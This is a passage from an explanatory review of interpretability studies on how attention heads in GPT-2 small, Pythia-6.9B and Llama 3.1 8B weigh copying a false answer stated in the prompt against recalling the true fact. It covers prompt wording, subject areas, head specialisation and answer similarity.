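The question also changes what an induction head would copy. In a Redefine prompt, an induction head that matches the last token would copy "Rome". In a question prompt, the last token is the colon after "Answer", and the only earlier colon comes after "Redefine". A head that matches only this token would attend to the first word of the false statement instead of its last.

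For many GPT-2 prompts, that first word is the true answer. If the prompt begins "Redefine: Honda Aviator", a head that attends to the word after the earlier colon will attend to "Honda", and literal copying can then help the fact win. Dotsinski and colleagues do not split the question results by whether the subject contains the answer, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 49.8% comes from recall.

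GPT-2 small still copies the false answer on half of the questions, even though matching the last token does not lead to it. Some heads must therefore find "Rome" in another way, perhaps by using information about the subject or the kind of answer the question calls for. The repeated sentence explains much of the copied answer's lead in the original prompt, but copying doesn't depend entirely on that repetition.

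### The layer curves for questions

In all three models, Dotsinski and colleagues found patterns of competition consistent with those on Redefine prompts. The heights of the curves changed more than their shapes:

- **GPT-2 small.** The final logit is about 20% lower than on Redefine prompts, and the two answers end almost level on average.
- **Pythia-6.9B.** The final logit falls by less than 10%, but the factual token now has the higher average score.
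- **Llama 3.1 8B.** The fall is again below 10%, and the question changes this model's curves least.

The averages in GPT-2 small are nearly equal, possibly because large margins in opposite directions cancel out. If so, the margin would still grow in late layers on individual prompts, even though the gap between the two average curves stays small.

The researchers suggest that the larger models are less prone to blind repetition because they are better at extracting the prompt's meaning, which the question leaves unchanged. The percentages are weak evidence for this. A logit has no natural zero, so a fall of 20% in one model isn't comparable with a fall of 10% in another. Pythia's smaller fall also reversed the order of the two averages, which the larger fall in GPT-2 small did not do.

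In GPT-2 small and Pythia, the counterfactual token's scores fell most noticeably in the earlier layers. The question can't have caused all of this drop. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the scores at "Rome" are identical for the same false statement whether a question or an incomplete sentence follows. Any difference at that position must come from the different sets of prompts. The new wording can affect only the scores in the second sentence, including those at the last position.

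Llama's early scores were already close to zero, so they had little room to fall. The researchers suggest that Llama may rely on an early mechanism that their methods miss and that is less affected by repetitive prompts. Small changes in these scores do not help test this, because the logit lens can barely read them.

### The opening words

Dotsinski and colleagues tested whether "Redefine" leads GPT-2 small to accept a new statement or whether the model repeats the sentence regardless of that word. They replaced the word with five alternatives in their 6,098 prompts and expected little change if the model was simply repeating. The shares below count only prompts on which the model gave one of the two answers.

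| Opening | Factual share, unmodified | Factual share, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 1.90% | 30.83% |
| Fact Check | 3.39% | 32.12% |
| Verify | 4.26% | 42.74% |
| Redefine | 4.98% | 46.15% |
| Validate | 6.28% | 50.16% |
| Assess | 6.38% | 49.13% |

The model copies the false answer more than 93% of the time with every opening, so copying doesn't require a particular word. "Redefine" is the only opening that could pass for an instruction to change a fact, but it doesn't produce the most copying. The opening does have some effect, since the fact's share is more than three times as high after "Assess" as after "Review".

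The researchers point out that "Assess" and "Validate" suggest doubt about the statement that follows, while "Review" and "Fact Check" often begin the titles of articles that have found evidence for a claim. This explanation is a guess based on six openings, and it does not account for why "Verify" should differ from "Validate", which means nearly the same thing.

After scaling, the gap between "Review" and "Assess" grows from 4.5 to 18.3 percentage points, and Dotsinski and colleagues conclude that scaling amplifies the effect of the opening. However, percentages near zero leave little room for a gap. The odds of the fact over the copied answer are about 3.5 times as high for "Assess" as for "Review" before scaling, but only about 2.2 times as high after. The openings may shift the margin between the two answers by similar amounts in both cases, with more prompts close enough to a tie after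 scaling for the shift to change the winner.

Campregher and colleagues tested nine other openings, including "Repeat", "New fact", "This is true" and "Pretend the following is true". They measured each head's contribution at the last position and found that the main heads in GPT-2 small always favoured the same answer as in the original prompt, and that their strength varied only a little. The winning answer can therefore change from one opening to another, as it does here, without a different set of heads.

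### Changing the sentence structure

An intermediate case between exact repetition and a question is a false statement that gives the same information in a different form. Campregher and colleagues used three sentence patterns:

- **Plain:** "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome."
- **Consider:** "Consider the Eiffel Tower. It is in Rome."
- **People know:** "Many people know the Eiffel Tower. It is in Rome."

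They combined each pattern for the false statement with each pattern for the text to complete, giving nine combinations. For each, they ran the original 10,000 GPT-2 prompts and scaled the attention of L10H7 and L11H10. Three of the combinations show the main contrast. The last three columns give the number of prompts on which the model chose the fact.

| False statement | Text to complete | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
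|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| Consider | Consider | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| Consider | Plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |

With the "Consider" pattern in both places, the model almost never gives the fact. When only the text to be completed is changed to the plain pattern, the model gives the fact 2,186 times instead of 45, without any intervention. Campregher and colleagues suggest that when the structures differ, the prompt signals less clearly that the model should copy the false answer.

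A difference in structure doesn't always have this effect. With a "Consider" statement followed by the "People know" pattern, the fact wins on only 259 prompts, compared with 412 for two plain sentences. Although the two patterns begin differently, both contain "the Eiffel Tower. It is in", so several tokens just before the answer still repeat.

The order of the patterns also matters. The fact wins on 603 prompts when the plain sentence comes first and the "Consider" pattern second, and on 2,186 when the order is reversed. In both orders, the only words the two parts share just before the answer are "is in". The counts probably differ because the text to complete also affects recall. "The Eiffel Tower is in" is the base prompt, whereas "It is in" requires the model to connect "It" with a name in an earlier sentence. The pronoun also fits a building or a car better than a person. The researchers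 kept all 10,000 prompts for every combination, so some prompts may test facts that the model cannot recall in the new wording.

The fact wins most often at α = 10 in all three combinations with matching patterns, and at α = 5 in all six with different patterns. This fits Campregher and colleagues' explanation that matching structures produce stronger copying, which requires a stronger boost to overcome. If the copied answer has only a small lead, α = 10 lowers it further than necessary and may bring up unrelated words. The best value in each case could lie elsewhere, because the researchers tested no values between 2 and 5, 5 and 10, or 10 and 100.

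In the grid, how often L10H7 and L11H10 decide the winner in the unmodified model also depends on the prompt format. With two plain sentences, setting their attention to the false answer to zero lowers the share of prompts the fact wins by only about 3.5 percentage points. With a "Consider" statement and a plain sentence to complete, the same change reduces the fact's wins from 2,186 to 506, a drop of almost 17 percentage points. The heads may be doing the same thing in both cases, because more of the "Consider" prompts may be close to a tie.

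### Subject areas

How well scaling L10H7 and L11H10 works also depends on the subject area. Dotsinski and colleagues found that it makes the fact the more frequent answer only for vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. Vehicles and computers dominate the GPT-2 data, so they largely determine the overall result.

In areas with fewer prompts, such as law and government, the counterfactual token scores higher throughout the network. The heads that contribute most also differ slightly from those in the original study. The researchers conclude that different areas activate different heads, which makes scaling a fixed pair of heads less effective.

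The weaker effect of scaling is not good evidence for this conclusion by itself, because the copied answer may start with a larger lead in these areas. The differences between the heads' contributions are more direct evidence, but Dotsinski and colleagues describe them as slight. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the cause is the subject area itself, the answer appearing in the subject's name, the wording or the difficulty of the facts.

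They also tested the intervention on MQuAKE, a dataset for evaluating changes to a model's stored facts. Most of its prompts concern entertainment, sports, and law and government. They extracted 8,346 prompts, but GPT-2 small completed only about 500 correctly, and 228 remained after they also required the model to give one of the two answers.

On this set, scaling had an even weaker effect. The largest relative gain was for computers and electronics, which went from two factual and seven counterfactual answers to eight factual and one counterfactual. Business and entertainment also showed gains, but most other areas changed little, and for "People and Society" the number of counterfactual answers rose. Because the area that changed most had only nine prompts, these results only hint that the intervention transfers poorly. Dotsinski and colleagues call for larger datasets for this reason.

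### Heads that depend on the kind of answer

An area such as "Computers and Electronics" combines a kind of subject, such as a product, with a kind of answer, such as a company. To separate the two, Campregher and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the sentence patterns in the data by kind of subject and kind of answer, and checked the results by hand. They then compared groups of 124 prompts that differed only in the kind of subject or only in the kind of answer.

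In GPT-2 small, the heads' contributions changed much more with the category of the answer than with the category of the subject. This makes sense for heads that attend to the stated answer, since that token is itself a place, a language or an organisation. In every category, two of the six heads compared (L10H7 and L11H10) still favoured the fact, and the other four, copying heads in layers 9 and 10, still favoured the stated answer.

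Pythia-6.9B shows stronger specialisation. Some of its heads have a large effect in one category and almost none in another:

| Head in Pythia-6.9B | Favours | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| L16H17 | Counterfactual token | Organisations |
| L19H31 | Counterfactual token | Other than organisations |
| L21H7 | Factual token | Organisations |
| L20H18 | Factual token | Other than organisations |
| L24H5 | Counterfactual token | Locations |
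| L24H5 | Factual token | Languages |

L20H18 is one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues scaled to make Pythia give more factual answers. If it has little effect when the answer is an organisation, the other two heads must produce most of the scaling's effect on those prompts. Campregher and colleagues did not run the scaling separately for each category, so they don't show how much this changes how often Pythia answers factually.

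L24H5 favours the counterfactual token for locations and the factual token for languages. Its average contribution to the margin over the whole dataset is only 0.03, so ranking heads by their averages would make it seem irrelevant. But its contributions have a standard deviation of 0.78, which means it often has a sizeable effect on individual prompts. Another head, L18H10, also favours different tokens in different categories and has an average of 0.00.

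A head can appear to promote the fact on one set of prompts and the copied answer on another without changing what it does. The strongest output directions of L24H5 contain many words related to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. Suppose such a head adds 1 to the logit of "English" on every prompt about languages. If "English" is the true answer on 60 of 100 prompts and the false one on 20, the head's average contribution to the margin is (20 − 60)/100 = −0.4, so it appears to promote the fact. If it also adds 1 to the logit of "Australia" on prompts about locations, where "Australia" is more often the false answer than the true one, it appears to promote the copied answer on those prompts.

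These numbers are invented, and Campregher and colleagues do not test this explanation. One test would be to compare the head's effect on the same word when it is the true answer and when it is a false one. If the head raised "English" equally in both cases, it would be promoting that word rather than promoting recall or copying in general.

The researchers see the contrast between GPT-2 small and Pythia as a sign that heads become more specialised as models grow, but note that confirming this would require testing several sizes of the same type of model. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, and the researchers used a different set of prompts for each.

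*Relation* is a narrower category than answer type, because "born in" and "located in" can both call for a city. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines sets of heads for particular relations in Llama 3.1 8B and whether interventions on them transfer. Its prompts give a true statement about another subject, such as Japan's capital, before asking for the capital of China. The model could wrongly copy "Tokyo", but the statement does not contradict anything it has learned. The paper calls this a weaker but cleaner test of copying, so the heads it examines may not be the ones that compete on a Redefine prompt.

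### When the two answers are similar

The choice of false answer also affects which answer wins. Ortu and colleagues represented the factual and counterfactual tokens as vectors using Word2Vec, which bases each word's vector on the words that occur near it. They measured the tokens' similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. They then sorted the 10,000 prompts by this value and divided them into ten groups of 1,000.

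At every model size tested, models gave the fact more often when the two answers were more similar. Pythia-6.9B gave the fact on almost 45% of prompts with the most similar answers, compared with 30% overall. Larger models gave the fact more often even when the answers were not similar.

Ortu and colleagues say that similar tokens "confuse" the model, because they treat the counterfactual token as the right answer to a prompt that begins with "Redefine". This describes the result but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation lies in how the model computes the scores. Let u and v be the output vectors for "Rome" and "Paris", both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. If copying adds c · u to the stream and recall adds r · v, then, ignoring normalisation,

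margin = (c · u + r · v) · (u − v) = (c − r)(1 − cos θ).

If copying is stronger than recall, "Rome" leads at any angle, but its lead shrinks as the vectors become more alike. When cos θ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the lead falls to a quarter of its previous size. Other influences on the stream, such as a general preference for common words, typically affect the margin in proportion to the length of u − v, which is √(2 − 2 cos θ) and falls only by half. They would therefore more often determine which answer wins, and the two answers would be closer to an even split without any increase in recall.

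This explanation fits a rise from 30% towards 50%, but it assumes that words with similar Word2Vec vectors also have similar output vectors in Pythia. The comparison may also partly reflect the kind of answer, because two languages might be more alike under Word2Vec than two companies. Ortu and colleagues did not hold the relation or the subject fixed across the groups. Pairing each true statement with one similar and one dissimilar false answer would hold both fixed.
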